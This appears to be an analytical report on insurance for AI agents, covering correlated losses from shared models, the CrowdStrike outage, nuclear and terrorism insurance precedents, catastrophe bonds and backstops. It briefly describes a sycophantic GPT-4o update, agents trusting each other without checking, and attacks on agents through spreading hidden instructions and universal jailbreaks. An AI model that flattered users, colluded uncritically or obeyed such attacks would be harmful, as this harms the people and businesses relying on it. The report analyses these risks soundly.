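The same problem limits what a clean record can establish. If 10,000 deployments of one model run for ten years without a serious failure, the record covers 100,000 deployment-years. If those were independent trials, the bound for records with no claims would put the yearly chance of failure below about 0.003%. For a shared failure, however, there have been only ten trials, one per year. If its yearly chance is q, the probability of ten clean years is (1 − q)¹⁰, which falls to 5% when q is about 26%. At 95% confidence, the record therefore rules out only yearly chances above about 26%. Showing that the chance is below 1% would take almost 300 clean years.

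Frequent releases do not make a clean record stronger evidence of a low annual risk. If the developer issues three versions a year and each could introduce a fault, ten clean years contain 30 trials, which limit the chance per release to a little under 10%. Over three releases, the limit is again about 26% a year.

Pooling loss records among insurers improves estimates for ordinary mistakes, but it adds little here if their customers all use the same model, because every insurer has observed the same ten years. Records from other models are more useful. Three providers with similar risks and independent failures would supply 30 provider-years in a decade and bring the limit for each to just under 10% a year. Near misses can add further evidence, since a bad update that a developer withdrew in time still shows that bad updates happen. Leung and colleagues note that the major providers publish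 status pages and analyses of their outages, although serious events are too rare to give a reliable rate.

### How agents can fail together

A faulty model update is the simplest way for thousands of agents to fail at once. In 2025 OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more agreeable, but withdrew the change a week later after many users found that it flattered them and reinforced delusions. Trout and colleagues point out that OpenAI deliberately changed the model's behaviour and only afterwards recognised the result as harmful. A similar change to a model behind refund agents could make them too willing to give customers what they ask for. Each deployer would lose a little on every refund, and its monitoring might show nothing unusual. Retiring a model can also change many companies' risk at once, because they all have to move to a replacement.

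An attack that works on one copy of a model may work on all of them, and anyone who can buy access to the model can practise on it before attacking other customers. Researchers have demonstrated hidden instructions that spread from agent to agent, "universal" methods of getting past safeguards, and weaknesses in the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. The flaw can also be in an application, as with a vulnerability that affected every agent on Salesforce's Agentforce platform and could have exposed customers' data. As of July 2026, Trout and colleagues knew of no major loss caused by an attack on a weakness common to all agents. They attribute this partly to fast patching, though a faulty update can spread just as quickly through the same channels.

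During a provider outage, agents stop working, so most of the loss is deployers' lost business. The fault may lie with the model's developer or with a cloud company. Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply roughly 60% of the cloud computing that agents run on. Trout and colleagues report that most application developers keep a backup with a second model provider. Backups work well in an outage because the software can detect that it has received no answer. They offer much less protection from a bad update, because the agent keeps answering and nothing triggers the switch. The backup can also fail along with the main system if both models run in the same data centres.

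Agents can also cause losses through their effects on one another, even if each works as its developer intended. Trout and colleagues compare this to trading programs whose reactions to each other's sales produce a sudden market crash. They also describe how, in early 2023, users coaxed Microsoft's Bing Chat into an "evil" persona and posted the results online. The chatbot then found those posts when it searched the web, which made the persona easier to bring out again. In an experiment with two agents, both correctly recognised a scam, but they took each other's agreement as confirmation and never checked independently. Neither case caused a large loss, but both matter to insurers because testing agents one at a time would miss them. Trout and colleagues believe that no more than 50 people in the world study such failures full-time.

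A court ruling can cause losses for many policyholders at once without any technical fault. If an appeal court makes deployers liable for a kind of mistake they previously did not have to pay for, claims can rise at every insurer. Backups and separate providers do not reduce this risk. Unexpected changes in legal doctrine contributed to the near-collapse of US liability insurance in the 1980s.

### How much protection different providers offer

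Trout and colleagues' statement that three companies supply over 80% of enterprise use comes from Menlo Ventures' *2025* (2025), a market report based on a survey of about 500 US business decision-makers and the firm's own spending model. Menlo put Anthropic at 40% of the market for access to language models, OpenAI at 27% and Google at 21%, a total of 88%. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, which it ranks first. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, from the rival venture capital firm a16z, puts OpenAI first, with about 56% of spending. The order matters less for accumulation risk than the combined share, and in both surveys a few companies dominate the market.

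Many companies use more than one AI provider. a16z cites a panel of 1,000 firms in which about 85% used OpenAI and nearly 55% used Anthropic, so around 40% or more must have used both. Some of these firms may still be unable to switch an agent from one provider to the other. If a firm uses one for software development and the other for customer service, a failure at either would stop part of its work.

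An insurer can partly protect itself by spreading its policies across providers. If the 10,000 policies in the example were divided equally among three models, each with an independent 1% chance of a failure that hits 30% of its users, a failure would cost $100 million instead of $300 million. Failures would be three times as frequent, so the pure premium would still be $1,300, but the standard deviation of the yearly total would fall from about $30 million to about $17 million. This benefit shrinks if the models tend to fail together, and disappears if they always fail in the same years.

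Evidence on whether models from different companies share weaknesses is mixed. Trout and colleagues cite an attempt to extract copyrighted books from several leading models of similar ability and age. The results differed greatly between companies, apparently because their safeguards differed. Universal methods of getting past safeguards, however, suggest that models do share weaknesses. Both findings come from deliberate attacks, and neither shows whether two models would pay the same wrong invoice in normal use.

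An insurer could measure how much two models' failures overlap by giving both the same set of tasks. If each fails 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both should fail on about one task in 10,000. If both fail on 30 in 10,000, then 30% of each model's failures are shared. A shared weakness can cause many losses at once if something triggers it across many deployments in a short time, such as a new kind of fraud. Without such a trigger, it can still produce a steady flow of small claims, so even a high overlap would not prove that losses will arrive together.

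Blier-Wong (2026), in *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling*, warns that insurers that reuse the same AI models come to depend on the same predictions and providers. If several insurers assessed applicants with one model that underestimated a certain risk, they would all undercharge for that risk.

### The CrowdStrike outage

The nearest precedent is the CrowdStrike outage of July 19, 2024, which did not involve AI. CrowdStrike, a security company, sent customers a routine update for Falcon, a program that monitors computers for attacks. A coding flaw in the update crashed machines running Microsoft Windows. *Unveiling the Global Impact of CrowdStrike Event* (2024), by the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter, reports that airlines cancelled or delayed more than 7,000 flights, although CrowdStrike issued a fix within about an hour. The company had nearly 24,000 customers, including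 almost 60% of the Fortune 500.

The CrowdStrike outage cost insurers much less than it cost the companies affected. Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft and expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of this, according to the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*. Delta Air Lines alone put its loss at $500 million, according to Claims Journal's *Billions in Damages From CrowdStrike Outage to Go Uninsured* (2024). Guy Carpenter estimated insured losses of $300 million to $1 billion, or 2% to 6% of annual cyber insurance premiums worldwide. A year later, people in the industry described the financial effect as negligible but the event as a "close call", according to Insurance Insider US's *The legacy of CrowdStrike’s outage, one year on*.

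Policy terms explain much of the difference. Cyber policies usually pay for lost business only after a waiting period of four to 12 hours, and many companies had a chance to recover before it ended. Some policies also had a low limit for failures not caused by an attack, or did not cover them at all. Also, fewer than 1% of companies with cyber insurance were affected.

Several of these circumstances would be less favourable if AI agents failed. A crashed computer is obvious and does nothing further, whereas a faulty agent can go on making payments or changing records for weeks. Guy Carpenter rated the cost of restoring data, investigating the incident and notifying customers as very low because the update neither corrupted nor exposed data, but a faulty agent could do both. A waiting period for lost business would not reduce a customer's claim for a wrong payment. The leading AI providers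 also supply most of the market, so a failure at one of them could reach a far larger share of policyholders, even if only some of those policyholders suffered a loss.

The outage also shows that a young market's loss history is a poor guide to its largest losses. The risk modelling firm CyberCube thought the outage could be the largest single insured loss in the 20 years of dedicated cyber insurance, yet it estimated from its model that the market should expect a loss of that size every two to six years. Both can be true because the market was much smaller for most of those 20 years. An insurer that had relied on the old losses would have been badly prepared for 2024.

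Guy Carpenter argues that insurers should worry about several medium-sized events as well as one enormous one. It counts five such events in cyber insurance between May 2023 and July 2024, including the CrowdStrike outage and the attack on the payments company Change Healthcare. If all five fell within one reinsurance period, they could cost more than 10% of premiums. The calculation for a single shared failure leaves out this possibility, which may be the more common cause of a bad year for agent insurers.

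### What insurers can do about it

Insurers' main defence is to exclude these losses. Trout and colleagues recommend that ordinary agent policies exclude losses caused by a failure of the underlying model, including outages, defects and hallucinations. In the example, excluding the shared failure would bring the pure premium back to $1,000, and the insurer would no longer need most of the $300 million in capital. Each deployer would then have a 0.3% chance each year of an uninsured $100,000 loss.

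Such an exclusion is hard to apply. When an agent quotes a false refund policy, the model may have invented it, or the deployer may have given the agent an outdated document. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that it is often impossible to tell which without proper logs, so the exclusion can turn uncertainty about risk into a dispute over a claim. Excluding every hallucination by the underlying model would also remove much of the cover customers want, because hallucinations are the most familiar mistake agents make. An exclusion only for failures that affect many of a provider's customers would preserve more of the cover, but the policy would have to define "many", and a deployer might not learn until months later whether other companies had the same problem.

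Aggregation clauses treat related losses as one claim. They determine how many deductibles the policyholder pays and how many times the limit applies. Billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the two towers of the World Trade Center were one event or two under the wording of the policies. Courts have often looked at whether losses happened at the same time and place, but these tests are of little use when one bad dataset leads to similar mistakes in different countries over several months.

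The clause can help either the insurer or the deployer. The table shows what the insurer pays a deployer with a $5,000 deductible and a $100,000 limit per claim after a faulty update causes its agents to make 50 errors.

| Cost of each error | Insurer pays if there are 50 claims | Insurer pays if there is one claim |
|---|---|---|
| $4,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| $10,000 | $250,000 | $100,000 |

Trout and colleagues suggest that policies state what makes errors related, such as a common dataset. This would reduce disputes, but a clause in one customer's policy does not limit the insurer's total payout when 3,000 customers have the same problem.

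A sub-limit, a lower limit for one kind of loss, reduces the insurer's total loss. If each policy in the example paid at most $20,000 for a provider's failure, the insurer's cost would fall from $300 million to $60 million, and the deployers would bear the other $240 million. The sub-limit protects the insurer less as it sells more policies, because ten times as many would expose it to $600 million. Trout and colleagues call exclusions and low limits "blunt (but effective) instruments" and want the market to outgrow them.

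Reinsurance, which insurers buy to cover their own losses, can lower the cost of holding capital. A large reinsurer can use the same money to back a model failure, a Florida hurricane and a Japanese earthquake, since all three are unlikely to happen in one year. But if many insurers buy cover for model failures, one faulty update could bring claims from all of them. Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers this build-up of losses across insurers. Investors could take some of the risk through catastrophe bonds, which stop repaying them if a specified event occurs, but nobody has agreed on what that event should be. A long outage might cause few insured losses, while a subtle error that never appears on a status page might cause many.

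Leung and colleagues expect simpler measures to come first, starting with providers promising to cover certain customer losses and deployers using a second model. Existing promises mostly cover intellectual property claims, and providers are unlikely to accept unlimited liability for what customers do with their models. Mutual insurers and government backstops might also help cover the largest losses.

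Scenario models help an insurer decide how much of this it needs. A modeller describes an event, estimates which policyholders it would hit and for how much, and assigns it a probability. Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge have done this for cyber catastrophes, and Trout and colleagues want equivalent scenarios for AI, with estimates of the losses expected once in 100 or 250 years. To build these scenarios, insurers need to know which providers, cloud companies and tools their customers depend on. Trout and colleagues say nobody tracks these dependencies systematically.

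Even with good data, the estimates may be rough. In the weeks after the CrowdStrike outage, modellers knew what had failed and for how long, but their estimates of insured losses still ranged from $300 million to $1.5 billion. Moody's warned that a final figure could take a long time because cyber policies do not use standard wording, according to Carrier Management. Guy Carpenter says commercial models disagree more about medium-sized events than about extreme ones. Modelling an AI failure that has never happened also requires a probability, which cannot be estimated precisely from claims or tests. An insurer can still use a scenario to find out whether a single provider's failure would bankrupt it. If so, that is reason enough to limit exposure to that provider, whatever the exact probability.

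### How large the risk is today

Trout and colleagues judge that accumulation risk from AI is "currently low or manageable through exclusions". They reason that most deployments are narrow and the market is young, so one failure is unlikely to spread across a large portfolio. There is some support for this in Menlo's survey, which found that only 16% of enterprise AI deployments in late 2025 were true agents, able to plan, act and adapt. Most of the others followed a fixed sequence of steps. Trout and colleagues expect the situation to change quickly as companies give agents more important work and depend more heavily on the same few providers.

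Leung and colleagues consider a model provider's failure the only truly new problem in insuring AI. Such a failure may begin with an ordinary update, whereas a hurricane starts outside the insured companies. Insurers can use a hurricane's wind speed as a rough measure of how bad the losses will be, but they have no comparable scale for a model's failure. A model's failure also breaks the assumption that losses are independent, has no natural maximum, and would require a premium higher than customers would pay. In the example, the capital charge alone is $2,400 a year to cover an expected loss of $300.

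Leung and colleagues' claim that the possible loss is unbounded applies better to the economy than to an insurer, whose losses are capped by policy limits. For 10,000 policies of $100,000 each, the maximum is $1 billion if each policy pays its limit once a year. They also say that a major provider failure that caused widespread losses without disrupting the insurance market would count against their view. The CrowdStrike outage came close to this for ordinary software, but insurers lost little partly because their policies covered so little of the damage, leaving companies with losses they had expected insurance to cover.

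Trout and colleagues' assessment of "manageable" also depends on insurers having the exclusions in place. Most of insurers' exposure to agents is still silent, so many policies may have no exclusion for a model provider's failure. An insurer that does not know which customers run agents, or on which models, also cannot calculate how much one bad update would cost it.

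## How insurers have priced rare and very large losses

Insurers have covered rare disasters with little claims data before, so their record can be used to test whether they usually charge too little. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) examines cyber, pandemic, nuclear and terrorism cover and concludes that insurers did reasonably well with risks they had recognised and very badly with those they had not considered. Trout works for AIUC and led *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. AIUC did not fund this study, but a finding that insurers can price catastrophes suits its business.

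### The record in four kinds of insurance

Trout judges prices mainly by the loss ratio. Insurers usually aim for 40% to 60%. A ratio above 90% suggests they charged too little or had unexpected claims, and a ratio below 40% suggests they charged too much.

| Insurance | Event | What happened to insurers | Had they recognised the risk, in Trout's view? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, 2017: about $3.1 billion insured | Loss ratio of 32.4%, lower than in earlier years | Yes |
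| Cyber | Surge in claims, 2020–21 | Much higher loss ratios, then rapid price rises | No |
| Life | COVID-19 deaths | Coped fairly well | Yes |
| Business interruption | COVID-19 lockdowns | Heavy losses | No |
| Nuclear liability | No US accident with major damage outside the plant | Steady profits | Yes |
| Terrorism | 11 September 2001: $32.5 billion insured | Depleted capital, then withdrawal | No |

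Life insurers provide the best evidence for Trout's conclusion. They had modelled pandemics using data from past epidemics, and solvency rules required them to hold capital for a pandemic, so they could pay claims when COVID-19 came. Their losses were also limited because the disease mostly killed older people, who tend to hold less life cover.

The cyber evidence is weaker, because cyber insurers have not yet faced the kind of loss that is hardest to price. NotPetya, malware that spread through companies' networks around the world, cost insurers about $3 billion, a tenth of what one 2023 model estimated for a US cyber loss expected once in 250 years ($30 billion). The 2017 loss ratio also leaves out claims under other kinds of policy. For example, the drugmaker Merck claimed about $1.4 billion for NotPetya under its property insurance. According to CSIS, Merck's insurers argued that the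 attack was an act of war, lost on appeal in 2023 and settled in January 2024. Trout acknowledges that exclusions and low sub-limits for catastrophes also helped to keep cyber insurance profitable.

Insurers may also have recognised the risks in the other rows. Many business interruption insurers thought their policies excluded pandemics, until courts ruled against them. The industry also already knew about terrorism. In 1992 and 1993, Provisional IRA bombs in London drove reinsurers out of the British terrorism market, and the government had to help set up a mutual reinsurer, Pool Re, to keep central London insurable. But US insurers had not recognised that an attack could be as large as the one in 2001.

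In both cases, someone in the industry already knew about the danger. Life insurers were modelling pandemics while insurers of business interruption and cyber risk were not. Insurers lost money because they failed to see which policies a known kind of event would affect. Insurers of AI agents could make the same mistake while most of their exposure is still silent.

### Why prices stay low for years and then jump

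Before September 2001, US commercial policies typically covered terrorism at no extra charge, even after earlier attacks had cost hundreds of millions of dollars. If insurers had expected an attack as costly as 11 September once in 50 years, they would have needed $650 million a year to cover the claims alone. An average of their past claims would have given a far lower figure.

Competition makes such a charge hard to introduce. An insurer that adds one loses customers to a rival that does not, and each year without a large loss makes the rival's price look right. In the earlier example of a shared failure, the rival has about a nine in ten chance of avoiding the loss for a decade. Trout expects a soft market, meaning a period of aggressive price-cutting, in AI insurance if a law requires many firms to buy modest amounts of cover, because insurers would want market share and claims data and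 would put off most of the work of estimating the risk.

Insurers partly protect themselves by charging more when they are unsure about a risk. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, sees this as a defence against the winner's curse, in which the company that most underestimates a risk quotes the lowest price and wins the business.

After a disaster, insurers pay claims out of their capital just as they are raising their estimates of the risk, so they have less money to back new policies. After 11 September, many insurers excluded terrorism or charged far more for it, and cut back other cover. At Chicago's O'Hare Airport, the price of each dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold, but this is an extreme case, and the old price had probably included almost nothing for terrorism. Trout and colleagues put the rise in property premiums at only 5%.

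The withdrawal of cover probably did more harm than the average price rise. Banks required borrowers to have insurance, so the lack of terrorism cover halted large construction projects and grounded airlines. Trout and colleagues estimate that the attacks cost about $150 billion in 2026 dollars, including $56 billion for deaths and damaged property. They attribute most of the cost to public fear and do not estimate how much the withdrawal of cover added. Insurers returned to the market after Congress created a federal reinsurance programme in the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 (TRIA). Specialist firms now sell models of terrorism risk, and underwriters distrust these models but prefer them to having no model.

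Cyber insurers went through a milder version of this cycle. Premiums were stable from 2017 to 2019, but claims surged in 2020 and 2021, and insurers quickly raised prices. Trout blames the pandemic, which moved staff onto poorly secured home connections and let criminals exploit people's fear. The law scholar Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff are more critical of the insurers. In their account, which CSIS summarises, cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, and their security requirements were shallow and unevenly enforced.

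Both explanations may be right. The pandemic explains the timing, and lax checks could explain why so many customers were easy targets. Trout points out that loss ratios and premiums have since returned to their earlier levels, as expected if the pandemic was the cause. But insurers also started verifying customers' security during the ransomware attacks, which could also explain the return.

Annual renewals let an insurer correct a price within a year or so, but only after it has paid the losses it underpriced. The correction raises the rate for every deployer in the class, including those with clean records. If the class rate doubled, a deployer with a 13% discount for a clean record would still pay 74% more than the old class rate.

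### How nuclear insurers priced without accident data

US utilities were unwilling to build nuclear plants without affordable insurance, and insurers had no past accidents to base a price on. Under the rule for clean records, an insurer would need about 60,000 reactor-years without a serious accident to be 95% confident that such accidents happen less than once in 20,000 reactor-years. A fleet of 100 reactors would take about 600 years to build up that record.

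Nuclear insurers therefore model the causes of an accident. Pumps, valves and pipes fail often enough to measure, but whole reactors do not. Suppose a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years, and each of two backup pumps fails to start one time in 100. If the pumps fail independently, all three failures coincide once in 10 million reactor-years. If something such as a flood also disables both pumps in one emergency out of 1,000, the figure rises to about once in 900,000. In this invented example, a model that left out the shared cause would underestimate the risk by a factor of 11. An agent's safeguards can also share a cause of failure, for example if the agent and the system that checks its payments run on the same AI model.

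Insurers seem to have estimated the risk of serious reactor accidents better than the government did. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers assumed serious damage to a reactor core would occur about once in 400 reactor-years. The leading official study, published in 1975, had estimated once in 20,000. According to Trout, a 1992 review of actual events found the insurers' figure more accurate.

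This is the strongest evidence in Trout's survey that insurers can price a catastrophe without past losses to learn from, but the comparison favours the insurers in two ways. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 came between the two estimates and may have led insurers to raise their prices. Premiums also include a loading for uncertainty, and unless the study removed all of it, the implied accident rate was higher than the one insurers expected.

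#### Inspections and the operators' mutual

Private insurers pooled their capital to cover nuclear liability. Their pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), is the only one that writes this insurance in the United States, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's fact sheet *Nuclear Insurance*. ANI's engineers inspect each site and give it a rating that can add a surcharge to the premium. The ratings correlate with the regulator's reports and with an industry safety index that is usually private, which suggests that ANI can tell well-run plants from badly run ones. However, there have been too few accidents to check whether the surcharges are the right size.

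American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) has also used a kind of experience rating for its customers as a group. According to its *About Us* page, ANI's predecessor began refunding "reserve premium" in the industry's early years. The insurers had held this money back for claims and returned some of it when they did not need it. Such refunds let insurers charge a cautious price at first without keeping the excess if the risk turns out to be lower.

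Plant operators also set up Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual (an insurer owned by its policyholders) that mainly covers damage to the plants themselves. It requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took the warnings to the company's board and the regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. Trout cites this as evidence of the institute's power. The pressure came from other operators and the threat of regulation, and a premium alone might not have had the same effect.

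#### The Price-Anderson Act

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made the market for nuclear liability insurance possible by requiring nuclear plant operators to buy insurance, directing liability for an accident to them, and limiting how much they would have to pay. Payment for an accident now comes in layers.

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | ANI | About $500 million |
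| Industry assessment | Operators of all reactors, after the accident | Up to $158 million per reactor, plus a possible 5% |
| Anything more | Congress decides whether to provide relief | No fixed amount |

The middle layer gives operators a financial reason to care about safety at other companies' plants. Trout and colleagues put the layer's total at about $13 billion, though at the regulator's figure of $158 million per reactor, a fleet of just under 100 would bring it closer to $15 billion.

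Federal indemnity, under which the government agreed to cover losses above the private insurance, gave operators much weaker incentives to operate safely. The government charged each plant a fixed rate per unit of maximum power output. Trout (2024) points out in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that an operator could lower this fee only by building a smaller reactor, not by running the plant more safely.

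Even if ANI priced its coverage perfectly, that coverage would pay for only a small part of the possible damage. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price Anderson Act* (2021) reports that the worst projected US accidents would cause offsite losses of $6.05 billion to $56.8 billion, depending on the plant, and that the Fukushima accident in Japan had cost more than $200 billion. ANI's $500 million in coverage is less than 1% of the highest US projection. Much of the financial history comes from the NRC's 2021 report to Congress, and the NRC acknowledges that experts at ANI contributed significantly to that report.

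### Making AI developers buy catastrophe cover

AI developers already need more cover than insurers will sell. According to CSIS, OpenAI has reportedly bought up to about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. An executive at Aon, which brokered the cover, said the insurance industry lacks the capacity to insure such companies.

Trout proposes that governments make a few leading developers buy insurance for specified catastrophes, with a limit of at least $2 billion. Policies could not exclude attacks on critical infrastructure, chemical or biological weapons, or failures across large numbers of agents. Developers also could not use a captive, an insurer that its parent company owns and that covers only that parent, because a captive would share its parent's interest in a low price. Trout thinks insurers would take the risk seriously if they had this much money at stake and could not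 exclude the worst cases. Requiring thousands of firms to buy $100 million of general AI cover would have less effect, since insurers could treat catastrophe as a minor part of a large portfolio.

Insurers may all refuse to sell the policy. Trout estimates from conversations with insurers that cover of up to a few hundred million dollars would cost 6% to 10% of the limit each year, compared with 0.05% to 0.5% for typical cyber insurance. At that price, $300 million of cover would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. Trout expects the market to fail for cover much above $500 million, and a mandate to buy that much would then stop developers from working at all.

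Trout proposes a mutual insurer owned by the AI developers. If they did not form one, the government could compel insurers to offer cover through a joint pool, at a higher price. A mutual returns its surplus to its members and could borrow engineers from the AI companies, where most of the expertise is. Its members would also benefit from funding safety research together. Friedman (2025) proposes making AI firms collectively liable for catastrophic damage, which would give them another reason to monitor one another.

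The nuclear industry could spread a loss among many more members than AI developers could. If five AI developers shared a $20 billion loss equally, each would pay $4 billion, or $5 billion if the one that caused it went bankrupt. The developers also compete directly, so they may not want to show each other's engineers how their systems work. Utilities had less to lose by sharing such information because they mostly served separate territories. A mutual might suit losses of a few billion dollars, but an accident large enough to bankrupt one member could also damage the others' business just when they had to pay.

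Schwarcz and Wolff also doubt that insurers can tell how risky one AI company is compared with another. Trout accepts that this would be hard, but replies that even a crude premium based on the scale of a company's operations would make the company pay more as it expanded. Such a premium could discourage growth that is not worth the risk, but it would not reward a developer for being more careful than a rival of the same size.

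### Catastrophe bonds

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes raising money from investors to cover AI catastrophes. A developer would set up a separate company to sell bonds and hold the proceeds in safe assets. In normal years the developer would pay the investors interest, much like a premium. If a defined AI catastrophe occurred, some or all of the money would go towards the damage and the investors would lose it. An independent index of safety practices would set part of the interest rate, so safer developers would pay less.

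The proposal assumes that investors would lose 2% of their money in an average year and would want an extra return of four to six times that:

yearly payment = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% of the money held

If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million total would support about $350 million to $500 million of cover. AI Frontiers suggests that this cover could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

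The clear advantage of catastrophe bonds over a mutual is that the money is already there when the disaster happens. This also makes them expensive, with the developer paying five to seven times the expected loss. The 2% is an assumption, and nobody has loss data to check the safety index against. Trout and colleagues report that catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market, and add that investors would know much less about the risk than the developers.

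The bond would also need an agreed trigger for paying out. Payouts based on court awards would match the losses but could take years. Payouts based on a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of resources above a set amount, would be quicker but might not match the losses. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, cite the CrowdStrike outage as an example of this mismatch. Investors like hurricane bonds because hurricanes seldom affect share prices. An AI disaster probably would, so buyers could lose money on their bonds and shares at once. AI Frontiers suggests that they could offset these losses by betting against technology shares.

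### A federal backstop

CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic AI losses, with layers like those of Price-Anderson. It takes its figures from Trout and colleagues, who suggest that private insurers cover about $500 million and an industry pool cover the low tens of billions before federal money becomes available. CSIS wants its proposed incident database built first, and it wants the law to define in advance what kind of model failure qualifies, how large the losses must be and which official decides. Disputes over such definitions can take years to resolve, and the Merck case was settled more than six years after the attack.

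A government backstop could prevent a repeat of the withdrawal in 2001, and only a government can raise hundreds of billions of dollars quickly. Leung and colleagues agree that, of the structures they compare, a backstop would offer the most capacity for extreme losses. They also consider it the least politically likely in the near term, because no AI disaster has yet forced the government to act.

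The main objection is that companies have less reason to prevent losses that the government will pay for. Trout and colleagues call the terrorism programme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has made policyholders less careful. CSIS prefers the nuclear design because private companies lose a great deal of money before the government pays anything. But that design preserves the incentive to prevent losses only up to the top of the industry layer. Once a developer has lost all it can lose, it has no financial reason to prevent a $50 billion disaster from becoming a $500 billion one.

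A federal backstop could weaken developers' reasons to limit risk even if it never paid out. Insurers that expect federal help above a certain loss can charge less from the start, and developers that pay less have less reason to limit the risk. CSIS overlooks this effect when it argues that a backstop would cost nothing if the private market could cope, because it would never pay out. The government could reduce the effect by charging for the guarantee.

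Refusing to offer a backstop would not entirely remove the problem, because companies may already expect a rescue. Governments tend to rescue important industries and help disaster victims even when they have not promised to. Trout argues that an explicit scheme can at least collect fees in advance.

The nuclear comparison also has a practical limit. CSIS notes that the United States has around a hundred commercial reactors at known sites under one regulator, whereas a faulty model could cause losses in thousands of companies with no common regulator. Officials would have to decide which losses the model caused and add them up before they knew whether the backstop applied.

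### Losses that no insurer could pay

Trout and colleagues regard AI disasters costing more than about $50 billion as nearly uninsurable in ordinary private markets. Their examples include the collapse of critical infrastructure, war and a biological attack with mass casualties. For scale, they put the direct health-related losses from COVID-19 at more than $10 trillion in the United States alone. A government might pay for part of such a loss through taxes and borrowing, but it could not compensate the victims of human extinction, which some experts consider a possible result of losing control of advanced AI.

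A premium does not reflect how far a loss could exceed the policy limit. Suppose a developer has $2 billion of cover and a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that costs at least that much. The insurer's expected payout for such a disaster is $2 million a year, whether it would cost $2 billion or $10 trillion. At $10 trillion, the expected harm is $10 billion a year, 5,000 times the expected payout. An insurer would have no reason to charge for the risk of human extinction, even if it put the yearly chance at 1%, because nobody would be left to claim.

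Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large to compensate. He proposes that courts add punitive damages in smaller cases linked to the risk of such a disaster, so that developers pay for that risk while someone can still collect. Trout objects that suitable cases may be hard to find, that courts' estimates of the risk would vary widely, and that the damages might be unconstitutional in the United States.

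Trout would instead have the government charge developers a fee each time they train a very large model. Regular surveys of experts would supply the probabilities, and a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum would reward answers that are more common than the respondents themselves predicted. In theory, honesty is then the best strategy for respondents who expect most others to be honest. But developers would have a reason to understate the risk, and Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing. Through the fee, developers would pay for the risk of disasters that no insurance premium can reflect. The fee would depend entirely on expert opinion, and claims records could never correct it for the very worst outcomes.

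## Whether premiums tied to past claims make the insured safer

For ordinary losses, where claims do arrive, experience rating might predict losses, so that riskier policyholders pay more. It might also reduce losses, because policyholders take more care when a claim will raise their premium. An insurer can achieve the first without the second. If the same haulage firms crash most often every year, charging them more matches the price to the risk even if nobody drives differently. Morris's study of motor insurers tested how well old losses predicted new ones, so it is not evidence about whether premiums changed anyone's driving.

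To measure a reduction, researchers need to estimate what the same policyholders would have done at a different price. The best studies do this using a change in the law or in an insurer's rules.

### Workers' compensation

Workers' compensation is the most direct test, because an employer's premium depends on its own past claims. *Systematic review of the prevention incentives of insurance and regulatory mechanisms* (Tompa, Trevithick and colleagues, 2007) found moderate evidence that stronger experience rating reduces injuries. *Update on a systematic literature review on the effectiveness of experience rating* (Tompa, Cullen and McLeod, 2012) reached a similar conclusion with newer and generally better studies. It found moderate evidence from six studies that injuries were less frequent after experience rating began, and from seven that they were less frequent and less severe where premiums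 responded more strongly to claims.

Both reviews graded the evidence by the number, quality and consistency of the studies. They did not calculate an average effect, so "moderate" describes the reviewers' confidence, not how much injuries fell.

Most studies in the 2007 review relied on crude proxies or natural experiments. Employer size is one possible proxy because a large employer's premium depends more on its own claims, but large employers also tend to have more safety staff. Mansfield, MacEachen and colleagues (2012), in *A critical review of literature on experience rating in workers' compensation systems*, object that many researchers drew substantial conclusions from such proxies and pooled data from places with different rules. A later review, *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, found no clear evidence that economic incentives work, although it missed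 some studies in the earlier reviews.

The evidence is better for fines than for premiums tied to past claims. The 2007 review found strong evidence that employers have fewer injuries after inspectors actually penalise them. Fines may work better partly because they come sooner. On NCCI's timetable, an injury in January 2019 would first affect the employer's premium in January 2021.

### When hiding a claim pays

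An employer can reduce its claims by preventing injuries, but also by disputing claims or discouraging workers from filing them. A study that counts claims can mistake the last two for better safety. Mansfield and colleagues found some research on how employers manage claims, but little of it focused directly on experience rating, so the reviews cannot show how much of the apparent improvement is real. A fall in severe injuries is stronger evidence of better safety than a fall in minor ones, because severe injuries are harder to hide.

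The temptation to hide a claim depends on the credibility weight. Under the simple experience rating formula, a claim raises the premium for as long as it stays in the record, and the increases add up to:

extra premium = Z × insurer's payment ÷ target loss ratio

For the deployer with 40 agents, the insurer aims for expected claims to equal 65% of premium, so it charges $1.54 for each dollar of expected claims. Each dollar of a new claim counts toward the premium at $1.54 multiplied by the credibility factor Z.

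| Credibility weight (Z) | Extra premium after the insurer pays $1,000 |
|---|---|
| 20% | $308 |
| 50% | $769 |
| 65% | $1,000 |
| 86% | $1,323 |

Once Z, the weight given to the deployer's own past claims, exceeds the target loss ratio, the deployer loses money by reporting a claim. A higher Z gives the deployer more reason to prevent losses, but also more reason to pay for them without reporting them. The formula leaves out interest and any cap on how much of a claim counts toward the premium.

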